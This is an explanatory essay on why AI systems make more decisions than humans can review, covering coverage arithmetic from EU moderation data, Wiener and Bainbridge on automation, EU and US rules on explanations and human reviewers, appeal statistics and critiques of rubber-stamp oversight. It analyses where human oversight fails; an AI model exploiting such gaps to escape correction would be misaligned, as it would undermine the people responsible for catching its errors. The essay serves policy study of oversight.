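# Human Oversight of AI Decisions Too Numerous to Review, and the Competitive Pressure Against Explanation

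## Why there are more decisions than people can review

Human oversight of artificial intelligence is people's ability to notice when an AI system decides wrongly and to change the outcome or the system. Software now removes posts, scores loan applicants, proposes changes to computer code and brakes cars, and in many of these jobs it makes far more decisions than the people responsible for it can review one by one. Reviewing more decisions costs money, as does explaining every decision, and a firm that does neither can be faster and cheaper than a rival that does both. The shortage of reviewers is therefore partly a result of competition between firms.

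### Decisions, explanations and loops

"Decision" has a broad meaning in this field, which affects how many decisions are counted. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), a paper that tries to clarify the vocabulary of human involvement, uses the word for any output of a decision process, whether a prediction, a recommendation, or an output that triggers an action. It cites the *SCHUFA* case, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself constitute an automated decision, so scores may have to be counted too.

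An explanation is an account, for a reviewer or the person affected, of why a system reached a particular decision. It is faithful if it gives the actual causes of the decision. Much of the difficulty with explanations is that a plausible but unfaithful one can read just as well.

A person is *in the loop* if no decision takes effect without their approval, and *on the loop* if decisions go ahead by default but the person watches and can step in. Baum and Laux call the first position a gate and the second a switch. The two can look almost identical on a screen. A standard scale of automation levels has one step at which the computer acts if the human approves, and a next step at which the human has a limited time to veto. If the human does nothing, the decision is blocked at the first step but goes ahead at the second.

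Neither position guarantees oversight. Someone who has to click "approve" on every item, and clicks without judging, is in the loop but oversees nothing. Baum and Laux reserve the term "human overseer" for a person on the loop who is systematically prepared and has a real chance to intervene and so reduce the risks substantially. This is stricter than ordinary usage, in which an attentive reviewer in the loop is also overseeing something.

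### How much people can read

Review capacity is the number of decisions that the available reviewers can examine properly in a given time. Coverage is the share of all decisions that a human examines. A single fraction connects them:

> coverage = (reviewers × working time each) / (decisions × time per review)

A fraction above 1 means spare capacity. Online content moderation in the European Union is an example of the fraction at scale. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that restricts a user's content must send that user a statement of reasons and also submit it to a public database. On 2 September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3,804,771,378 statements for the previous 180 days, from 367 active platforms, with 43% of the decisions fully automated.

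That is about 21.1 million statements a day, of which about 9.1 million concern fully automated decisions, or 105 every second. If a reviewer spends one minute on each automated decision and reads for six hours a day, they can review 360 a day. Reviewing all of them would take about 25,000 people working every day of the year, or about 35,000 working five days a week, not counting holidays.

The one minute is an assumption, and the answer moves in proportion to it:

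| Time per review | Reviewers needed to read every automated decision | Coverage with 1,000 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | about 4,200 | 24% |
| 1 minute | about 25,000 | 4% |
| 10 minutes | about 250,000 | 0.4% |

Needing 25,000 reviewers is not really impossible. Spread evenly over 367 platforms, that is about 69 each, though the load could be uneven, and a platform with a tenth of the automated decisions would need about 2,500. These figures support the claim that reading every decision would be expensive, but they don't show that it can't be done. Someone who thinks the decisions are important enough could reasonably reply that the platforms should pay.

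The reply is harder to sustain because the count is incomplete. A statement of reasons exists only where a platform restricted something, so the count omits every post that a system checked and left alone, as well as decisions in lending, hiring, medicine, software and other fields. On the other hand, "fully automated" means only that no person was involved, so some of the counted decisions may come from simple filters that few people would call AI. The number of decisions and the capacity to review them also grow in different ways. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that an operator with suitable hardware can run additional copies of a trained model without repeating the training, whereas each additional human expert has to be trained. If decisions double while the review staff stays the same, the share that can be reviewed halves.

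A shortage of reviewers causes delays if decisions must wait for approval, and leaves decisions unexamined if they don't. At a minute per item, 1,000 reviewers can clear 360,000 decisions a day. If they must approve each decision before it takes effect, a single day's nine million automated decisions would keep them busy for 25 days, with another nine million arriving each day. If the same reviewers are on the loop, monitoring decisions without holding them up, nothing waits, but about 96% of the decisions take effect unread. Delay affects the firm at once, while an unread mistake may harm somebody else later, possibly without anyone tracing it back. A firm in a hurry therefore has a reason to switch from approval to monitoring even without pressure from competitors.

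Coverage also limits how many errors review can correct. The detection rate is the share of wrong decisions shown to a reviewer that the reviewer catches. If reviewers pick decisions at random, the share of all wrong decisions they catch is coverage times detection rate. At 4% coverage, a perfect reviewer leaves 96% of errors uncorrected, and a reviewer with a 50% detection rate leaves 98%. The 50% is only an illustration, since real detection rates have to be measured. Reviewers can catch more if they can identify the decisions most likely to be wrong, but the result then depends heavily on how they choose.

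Explanations affect the fraction by changing how long each review takes. A good explanation shortens the review because the reviewer doesn't have to reconstruct the case, while a long or vague one only adds reading. All 3.8 billion decisions in the EU figures already come with a statement of reasons, so platforms can evidently produce some kind of explanation at that volume. Reading them all, at a minute each, would still take about 59,000 people a day. The statements may help the users who receive them, but producing them doesn't add reviewers.

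### Too many, too fast, too complex

People who say that humans can't keep up with AI may mean any of three things: there are too many decisions to review, a decision takes effect too fast for anyone to stop it, or a decision is too complex for a person to follow, however long they look. One way to tell these apart is to ask how much a thousand more reviewers would help.

Where the obstacle is volume, reviewers help in proportion to their number. Unsafe or non-compliant products are among the most frequently reported violations in the EU database. A person can often judge such a listing easily, and the platform can restore it if it was removed by mistake. These listings are hard to review only because there are millions of them.

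Adding reviewers doesn't help when decisions happen too fast for people to intervene. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car that brakes in an emergency. No human can correct the braking while it happens, even if the car brakes this way only once a year. People can set the sensitivity or trigger distance beforehand, which affects future braking but doesn't let them control any particular instance.

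Complexity is a different obstacle because more time or more reviewers may not overcome it. A reviewer judging one move by a game-playing program stronger than any human player can see the move, study it all afternoon, and take it back afterward, but may still be unable to say whether it was a mistake. Adding a thousand more reviewers would help only if one of them understood the position better.

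Sienicki and Sienicki write that speed, complexity and decision volume can undermine direct review. They also write that a reviewer's approval is mostly a formality unless the reviewer has four things: usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, the authority to step in, and some way to alter the result. Volume uses up the time, complexity makes the evidence unusable, and speed removes the means of changing the result. None of them affects authority, which is the easiest of the four for an organisation to grant on paper. A named reviewer can therefore have full power to reject a decision but lack the evidence, the time and the means to change the result.

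Actual cases tend to combine several causes. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a column from the Financial Times, describes military targeting systems that leave the final decision to people while greatly increasing the number of potential targets, in a process that has shrunk from hours to minutes or even seconds. The same column mentions a reported rule at Amazon that senior engineers must sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Unlike a braking decision, a code change can wait for approval, but senior engineers are scarce and AI tools increase the flow of work to them.

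The obstacles are worth separating because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. A compulsory pause before a decision takes effect gives people a chance to stop it, but pausing nine million decisions a day mostly creates a queue. A clearer explanation may help a reviewer who is lost in a complicated case, but not the passenger of a braking car, who has no time to use it.

### Wiener, Samuel and Bainbridge

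The argument is much older than the current technology. Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), presented it in a lecture in Chicago in December 1959 and published it in *Science* in May 1960. Computers were spreading quickly. Hong (2004) reports in *Man and Machine in the 1960s* that American manufacturing used seven general-purpose digital machines in 1951 and 7,500 within ten years.

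Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, granted that people can eventually understand any machine they build. He worried that if the machine works faster than its operators think, they may understand what it did only long after it has finished, when their criticism is no longer relevant. He compared them to a driver whose car has already hit the wall by the time the driver reacts.

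Wiener also saw that an off switch isn't enough, because human action depends on feedback. He compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who can't stand up because he gets no feedback about his body's position. An operator may likewise have full power to stop a machine but not learn in time when to use it. Even a slow machine is too fast if its operator learns the results too late. In Wiener's example, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum production may go bankrupt on unsalable bottles before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier.

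Wiener also makes an argument about complexity in the article. Checkers programs of the day could outplay their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, and Wiener thought such techniques deprived the designer and operator of an effective understanding of many of the steps by which the machine reached its conclusions. He says little about the number of decisions. He was thinking about one machine with one dangerous task, and he advised being quite sure of the purpose before switching it on.

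Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had written the best-known of those checkers programs, replied in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that it has no will, and that any intentions it seems to show are either the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. Samuel does not seem to have softened much. He praised another of Wiener's papers as level-headed in his comments in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (Samuel, 1981), and contrasted it with later ones such as the 1960 article.

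Samuel's reply concerns where a machine's behaviour comes from, while Wiener's complaint was mostly about time. Even if Samuel is right that every output follows from the programmer's instructions, working out what follows from them can take people longer than the machine takes to act. Nor does his point about will add reviewers for nine million decisions a day. But if the behaviour comes from the rules, then perhaps people should check the rules instead of the individual outputs. It is unclear how well that works for systems whose behaviour comes largely from training data.

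*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, discusses automation in process plants, with some examples from aircraft flight decks. Its central irony is that engineers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to make sure it is doing the job properly. A computer that can make fully specified decisions makes them faster than a person, weighs more factors, and applies more exact criteria, so the operator can't check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" because, if human judgement wasn't good enough for the job in the first place, it is unclear whose answer should prevail when the operator and the computer disagree.

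Citing vigilance experiments from 1950, Bainbridge put the limit of effective visual attention at about half an hour when very little is happening. Alarms can replace constant watching, but someone then has to notice when an alarm fails. Keeping a log doesn't ensure attention either, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also need time to understand the process, and those about to take over manual control would come in a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for it. This is a reason to doubt the one-minute review in the calculation above, which assumes the reviewer already knows the context. The half-hour limit applies less directly to moderators, because Bainbridge's operators were waiting for rare faults. Moderators face a constant stream of items, and boredom may work differently there.

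Two remarks in Bainbridge's paper anticipate most of the later debate. The first is that if people must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to decide by methods and at a rate they can follow, even when this isn't the most efficient way technically. Bainbridge wrote this decades before anyone worried about AI firms racing each other, and a competitor can avoid the loss of efficiency by not making its decisions reviewable. The second remark is that failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that if nobody can provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built.

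There are five main views about this shortage of human attention. The first is that every serious decision needs a stated reason and a human reviewer. The second is that people should supervise the system instead of its separate decisions, the third is that AI should review AI, and the fourth is that the number of decisions should be limited to what people can review. The fifth is closer to a warning that competition penalises anyone who spends money on explanation and review. Much of the disagreement is about three questions of fact: what human reviewers catch when the volume is high, what explanations cost and whether they improve review, and whether competition eliminates both explanation and review.

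## The case for a stated reason and a human reviewer in each serious decision

On the most demanding view, a shortage of human reviewers doesn't reduce what a person is owed when software makes a serious decision about her. If a bank's software turns down a mortgage application, the applicant may lose a house because of a wrong address or somebody else's debt. The bank therefore owes her a reason specific enough to dispute and access to a person who can change the result, even if it decided 40,000 other applications the same day. A busy hospital still has to ask each patient for consent. Similarly, the view holds, a bank that can't meet these obligations at its current volume should hire more people or decide fewer cases.

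Philosophers have defended the reason and the reviewer separately. Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people need a right to a reason for what she calls informed self-advocacy, because they can't look after their own interests in an institution if they don't know how it makes decisions about them. Reuben Binns, in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022), connects the reviewer to individual justice, the idea that each case deserves assessment on its own merits. A statistical model treats a loan applicant like earlier applicants with similar data. If she missed payments because she was in hospital, and the model has no field for that, a reviewer has to be able to notice the reason.

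A bank's software may well make fewer mistakes than its loan officers did, but that gives a wrongly refused applicant nothing she can use. A fault in the software can also affect thousands of people in the same way, and the bank may learn of it from their complaints.

American courts have been less absolute about this. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required New York to give welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments, with an impartial decision maker who states the reasons and the evidence for the decision. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court let the government stop disability benefits without a prior hearing. It told judges to weigh the person's interest, the risk of error and the value of extra safeguards against the government's interest, including the cost. Volume matters under that test because more decisions cost more to review.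 Much of the disagreement is over whether people have a right to a reason and a reviewer regardless of cost, or whether these precautions are justified only where they prevent enough mistakes.

The claim covers only serious decisions, so it is less extreme than it sounds. Hardly anyone wants a hearing for every deleted comment, and many of the EU's 21 million daily moderation decisions are probably similarly minor.

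### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if that decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the firm must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A firm relying on either exception can therefore automate every decision and provide a human reviewer only to those who ask.

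Even the regulators who enforce the right accept that volume can help a firm qualify for the contract exception. In its 2018 guidelines, the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of EU data protection authorities, gave the example of an employer that receives tens of thousands of job applications. It wrote that automated shortlisting may be necessary if people can't practically sift that many.

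The Court of Justice has made Article 22 harder to avoid. In its December 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling (C-634/21), it held that a credit score itself counts as a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the lender might not know how the score was produced and the credit agency, which did know, would not have to explain it. They also read the article as a prohibition in principle, which a firm can break even if nobody complains.

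*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, concerned a customer whom a mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The words "actually applied" come close to requiring a faithful explanation. Providing a complex formula would not be enough, but the judges suggested that it might be enough to show how far different personal data would have changed the result. A firm that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

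In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the provision would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states' first draft, which the German news site netzpolitik.org published with its article *Datenschutz-Reform*, deleted the change. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, describes a compromise that keeps the prohibition but adds a recital, a passage that guides interpretation. Under the recital, automation could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. The recital may matter more in practice than the wording of Article 22, because a bank could then automate its loan decisions even if it had enough loan officers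 to make them.

None of this is law yet, so the original Article 22 still applies in December 2026. The Council announced its negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament is expected to agree its own position in February, and the two can start negotiating only after that, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026).

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including many of those used for credit scoring, hiring and public benefits. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override an output, stop the system, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The article doesn't require anyone to approve each output, with a narrow exception for biometric identification. Article 86 gives people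 a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision when a decision based on such a system significantly harms them.

Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed it in the AI part of the omnibus, which it adopted on 29 June according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* reported that Parliament and Council had both favoured these dates by the spring. The effect on Article 86 is less clear. It belongs to a different chapter of the act but covers only high-risk systems, so it may have little practical effect until the rules on those systems apply.

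### Credit, insurance and firing in the United States

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that turns down an application must send an adverse-action notice, normally within 30 days. The notice must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant missed the required score isn't enough. The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau added that lenders aren't excused from giving reasons because their algorithm is too complex to explain.

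Lenders can meet this duty at high volume because software can pick the reasons. The commentary accepts several methods. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants, and then report the largest shortfalls. Here are both methods for an invented applicant who scores 140 points when the pass mark is 170:

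| Factor | Applicant | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 45 | 5 | 50 | 10 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 30 | 10 | 45 | 25 |
| Card balances | 30 | 45 | 15 | 40 | 10 |
| Missed payments | 50 | 55 | 5 | 60 | 10 |
| Total | 140 | 175 | 35 | 195 | 55 |

Her main problem is card balances when she is compared with people who only just passed, and a short credit history when she is compared with everyone. She might be able to pay down the balances this year, but she can do little about the short history except wait. Both reasons accurately describe the scoring system, and the lender chooses which one she hears first.

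The commentary discourages giving more than four reasons in a notice, and a lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The lender also has no duty to have a person reconsider its decision, although other legislation lets the applicant dispute mistakes in her credit file.

State laws on health insurance focus on the human reviewer. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars insurers from letting an AI tool deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, and reserves that judgement for a licensed clinician. An Arizona law in force since July 2026 requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and exercise independent medical judgement. These laws target refusals, so insurers can still let software approve treatments. That saves clinicians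 a lot of time, and the mistakes nobody reviews mostly favour the patient. California has since extended the principle to hospitals and clinics. AB 1979 bars them from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026. It forbids employers from relying solely on an automated system to fire or discipline someone. If they rely primarily on one, a person must corroborate its output, and they can't use output that isn't corroborated. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reads timecards and reports chronic absenteeism when the employee's file shows protected leave, in which case the employer can't use the output as grounds for dismissal. That article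 says the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* is probably right in giving 1 July 2027 for SB 947 and January for the related bills.

The reviewer may corroborate the output with either the information underlying it or other material, such as personnel records and witness interviews. A manager who only rereads the timecards could therefore arguably comply, though he would not learn about the leave. The worker gets a written notice that the employer relied primarily on software and that a person confirmed the result, along with a contact for questions. She can ask for a meaningful description of her own data that the system used. This doesn't amount to an explanation of the decision, because she could learn which timecards the software used without learning how they affected the result.

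Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that also covered hiring, promotion and pay. He objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). The legislature responded by restricting the duty to the decisions that hurt workers most. The new version also dropped protections for gig workers, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'*, although software may manage them more closely than it manages most employees.

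The laws differ in which half of the claim they honour:

| Law | Reason for the person | Human reviewer | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Logic actually applied, on request | By default, but only on request under the contract and consent exceptions | In force, with amendments under negotiation |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 86 | System's role and main elements of the decision, on request | Someone able to override the system | Article 14 from December 2027 at the earliest, Article 86 unclear |
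| US credit law | Principal reasons | None | In force |
| California SB 1120 (health insurance) | Clinical reasons, under existing state law | Licensed clinician decides | In force |
| California SB 947 (firing and discipline) | Description of the worker's data, on request | Someone corroborates the output | From 2027 |

### What counts as a review

Article 22 covers decisions made "solely" by automated means. Under the 2018 guidelines, a firm can't avoid it by paying someone to click through the results. The guidelines require meaningful oversight by a person with the authority and competence to change the decision.

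In *TechDispatch #2/2025*, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for EU institutions, describes in more detail what meaningful oversight requires. It calls oversight meaningful if a person's active involvement improves the quality of the decisions. It says reviewers need information, a means of overriding the system, the freedom to disagree with the system, and intentions that fit the job. The EDPS takes these conditions from research by Sterz and colleagues. It states that the paper isn't a legal interpretation, so a firm can't treat it as a test for compliance.

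The EDPS gives a good example of why intentions are worth regulating in Robodebt, an Australian scheme that matched tax and benefit records and sent debt notices to welfare recipients. Employees were formally responsible for validating the notices and could override them, but management set targets that favoured volume over accuracy, and many employees processed the notices without proper review. In Poland's employment service, where software sorted job seekers into three categories of support between 2014 and 2019, advisers lacked the freedom to override decisions in practice. They were formally allowed to change a category, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides.

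The EDPS sets no minimum review time, because the time needed depends on the question. A reviewer can quickly confirm that a photograph shows someone driving, but needs longer to judge whether it shows an offence. The one-minute review in the earlier calculation might be enough for the photograph, but would be far too short for a contested dismissal.

Outsiders will find it hard to check whether oversight improves decisions. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The agreement rate alone doesn't show whether the officers agreed because the system was usually right or because they had stopped thinking about it. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants the organisation to treat the system as if it were operating on its own. This resembles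 the reasoning in *SCHUFA*, although the EDPS doesn't claim that recommendations are automated decisions.

### Appeals

An appeal system can give people individual treatment even when reviewers are scarce. Software makes every initial decision, each person gets a reason, and human reviewers look only at disputed cases. The EU's Digital Services Act works roughly like this for online platforms. A platform may restrict a post automatically, but it must offer an internal appeal that isn't decided by software alone. A user who loses can go to court or to an out-of-court settlement body, whose decisions don't bind the platform.

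The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems, and that the platforms reversed 30% of them. Spread over two years, that is about 226,000 appeals a day. At ten minutes each, about 6,300 reviewers could handle them all, while reading every automated decision would take 250,000.

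The people affected also have information that the system may lack, such as that a post was a joke or that a missed payment was the bank's mistake. Random sampling can't use that information. The EDPS points out that sampling usually finds errors after the decision has taken effect, and that people outside the sample may have no immediate way to get a wrong decision corrected. Someone who believes in individual treatment will find it hard to accept that a person's chance of a remedy depends on random selection.

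It is tempting to read the 30% as an error rate and conclude that platforms get almost a third of their decisions wrong. But users choose which decisions to appeal, and someone who knows they broke the rules may not bother. If *e* is the share of all decisions that are wrong, *w* the chance that a user appeals a wrong decision, and *r* the chance that a user appeals a right one, then:

> share of appeals that succeed = (e × w) / (e × w + (1 − e) × r)

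This assumes that platforms reverse exactly the wrong decisions. The success rate alone can't determine *e*, because it also depends on how much likelier people are to appeal a wrong decision than a right one. Users seem to appeal about 1% of decisions, if the 226,000 daily appeals are set against the 21 million daily statements in the EU database in 2026. The periods differ, so this is only a rough figure. With a 1% appeal rate and a 30% success rate, the possibilities look like this:

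| Chance of appealing a wrong decision, compared with a right one | Share of all decisions that are wrong | Share of wrong decisions that appeals correct |
|---|---|---|
| Half as high | 46% | 0.7% |
| The same | 30% | 1% |
| 10 times as high | 4% | 7% |
| 100 times as high | 0.4% | 70% |

The published reversal rate could therefore come from a system that rarely makes mistakes and corrects most of them, or from one that is wrong almost half the time and corrects almost none of its mistakes. To find out which, someone would have to review a random sample of the decisions that nobody appealed.

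A reversal also isn't the same as an error, because the platform is judging its own work. It might restore a post when giving in is easier than arguing, or it might reject a valid appeal.

The settlement bodies are at least independent. They reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Their sample is even more selective, though, because it includes only disputes that users were determined enough to take outside the platform. Users file about 41 million internal appeals across all platforms in an average half-year. Some of the reversals may also have little to do with the merits of the case, because Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, can decide for the user by default if a platform fails to send it the disputed content.

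If few people appeal, most wrong decisions stand, however good the appeal reviewers are. KFF, a health policy research group, studied requests for prior approval that private insurers denied in 2023 under Medicare, the US health programme for older people. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and the insurers wholly or partly reversed 81.7% of those appealed. Nobody knows how many of the 88% that weren't appealed were also wrong. Sick people may have less energy for paperwork, and a patient whose doctor doesn't help may go without the treatment.

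Some people can't appeal a decision because they don't know about it. A job applicant who hears nothing may assume the employer hired somebody better, when software rejected her in the first second. A notice therefore has some value even if its explanation is poor.

### Whether anyone learns from automated reasons

Platforms already file billions of statements of reasons under the Digital Services Act. The Act requires each statement to include the facts and circumstances behind the decision, the legal ground or platform rule, why the content falls under that ground or rule, whether the platform used automation, and how to appeal. The statement should be as precise and specific as is reasonably possible.

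Researchers who have examined the filings have found problems with them. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA's Transparency Database*, analysed all 353 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. They compared the statements with the platforms' own transparency reports and found a notable share of the data inconsistent, with X's data the worst. Kaushal and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, studied 131 million statements from November 2023. They found some gains in transparency but considered compliance problematic, partly because the database's structure leaves platforms so much discretion over what to disclose.

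Both studies cover the database's first months, and platforms may have improved since. The studies also can't measure what users understood. Platforms must keep personal data out of the database, and it doesn't contain the posts, so a researcher can't check whether a post reported as misleading broke the platform's rule. The user has the post but may not know which sentence the platform objected to.

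The users who filed the 165 million appeals evidently knew that something had happened to their content and where to complain, but they may not have known why it had happened. Platforms later withdrew nearly 50 million of those decisions, and had presumably given a reason for most of them. A stated reason evidently doesn't guarantee a justified decision, though it may have helped some of those users win their appeals.

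How easily a firm can give a useful reason depends on how its system decides. With a points table like the lender's, the decision is a sum, so the software can give accurate reasons with almost no extra work by listing the parts. A platform that removes posts containing a banned link can report the link. A large model that judges a post from its wording and context has no such list, so its explanations may not reflect how it reached the decision. For these systems, a firm could follow the Court of Justice's suggestion and show which changes to the data would have altered the result. The firm can test each change by rerunning the case with it, but there may be many such changes, and somebody has to choose which to report.

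According to the European Commission, platforms were enforcing their own terms and conditions in 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025. A user who gets an accurate reason can therefore usually argue only that the platform misread its own rule. If the rule is bad, an individual appeal is a poor way to change it. The stated reasons may be more useful for changing rules when they are studied in bulk, since a researcher can count how often a platform applies one rule, and a regulator can ask about a sudden rise even if no user learned anything from the notice.

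## The case for supervising the system instead of each decision

A regulator who studies stated reasons in bulk is judging how well a system works, not whether one decision was right. On a second view, this should be the main job of human oversight wherever there are too many decisions to read. People would write the rules, measure how often the system gets things wrong, and set limits at which it stops. Drug factories already work in much this way. Because testing a tablet destroys it, they test a sample from each batch and scrap the batch if the sample fails.

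Supporters of this view object to case-by-case review partly because of its cost, but more because they think a reviewer who signs off on thousands of decisions makes everyone feel safer than they are.

### False comfort

Ben Green, who works on public policy at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He found that people are mostly unable to do the checking the policies require, and that the promise of human oversight helps agencies justify algorithms they shouldn't be using.

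Suppose a vendor offers a welfare agency software that wrongly stops 2% of payments. The agency would probably refuse to run it unsupervised, but it might agree if a caseworker signed off on every decision. If the caseworker catches one mistake in ten, the agency still wrongly stops 1.8% of payments. The vendor can say that its software only gives advice, and the agency can blame the caseworker. People on benefits would have been better off without the caseworker, because then the agency wouldn't have bought the software.

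European regulators try to prevent this by insisting that review be meaningful. Green doubts that a stricter definition is enough. The Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021) quotes his warning in Slate against presenting even "meaningful" human involvement as an antidote to the harm algorithms do. According to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), he told the Financial Times that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule, and that people may not be good at judging a decision such as a ban on a Gmail account.

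More recent evidence supports the same conclusion, though less decisively. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of over a hundred studies in which people and AI systems working together did worse than whichever of them was better alone. The losses came in decision tasks, and where the AI already outperformed the person. But a team can do worse than its better member and still beat the weaker one, so these results don't show that a reviewer adds nothing to a mediocre system. The paper also describes an incentive for firms to exaggerate the reviewer's role, because the EU's proposed AI liability directive, since withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a person played a part.

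Green proposes "institutional oversight," under which an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all for a given kind of decision, and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works, before adopting it. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only if the public approved. This is in some ways more demanding than having a person review every case, because an agency without evidence could not use the algorithm. It is less clear how the proposal would work for a bank or a social media platform, because neither answers to voters.

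The caseworker who takes the blame is what *Moral Crumple Zones* (Madeleine Clare Elish, 2019) calls a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, this person absorbs the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that the safety system had started, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generators, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full during the accident.

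Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018 while its safety driver was glancing down. Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. The Volvo's built-in emergency braking would probably have stopped the car in time, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

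Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error, and the press blamed the computer. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. Operators may be more likely to be blamed when an accident is public from the start.

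These cases offer the second view limited support, because neither the plant operators nor the safety driver approved decisions one by one. They watched a system and were supposed to step in when it failed, which is close to what the view recommends. Moving a caseworker from individual files to a dashboard therefore won't stop her from becoming a crumple zone. It would help to hold responsible the people who had real control, such as whoever decided to disable the Volvo's brakes.

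### Accuracy without explanation

The philosopher Alex John London made a similar argument about explanations in 2019, using medicine as his example. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. They trusted both drugs because patients got better. Doctors have also made bad mistakes by trusting theories. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed removing as much tissue as possible made the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed the theory was false.

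London concludes that where people understand causes poorly, careful tests of accuracy protect patients better than explanations do. A hospital that chooses a less accurate model because it is easier to explain will miss some diagnoses that the more accurate model would have made. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". London also wants regulators to confine each system to the specific tasks it was tested on, and hospitals to compare it with standard care in prospective trials and keep auditing it afterwards.

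The best-known example on the other side is a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, where they did well. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to send home, asthma patients could have died. The computer scientist Rich Caruana and his colleagues therefore preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London replies that the original model accurately predicted who would die under existing care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs care.

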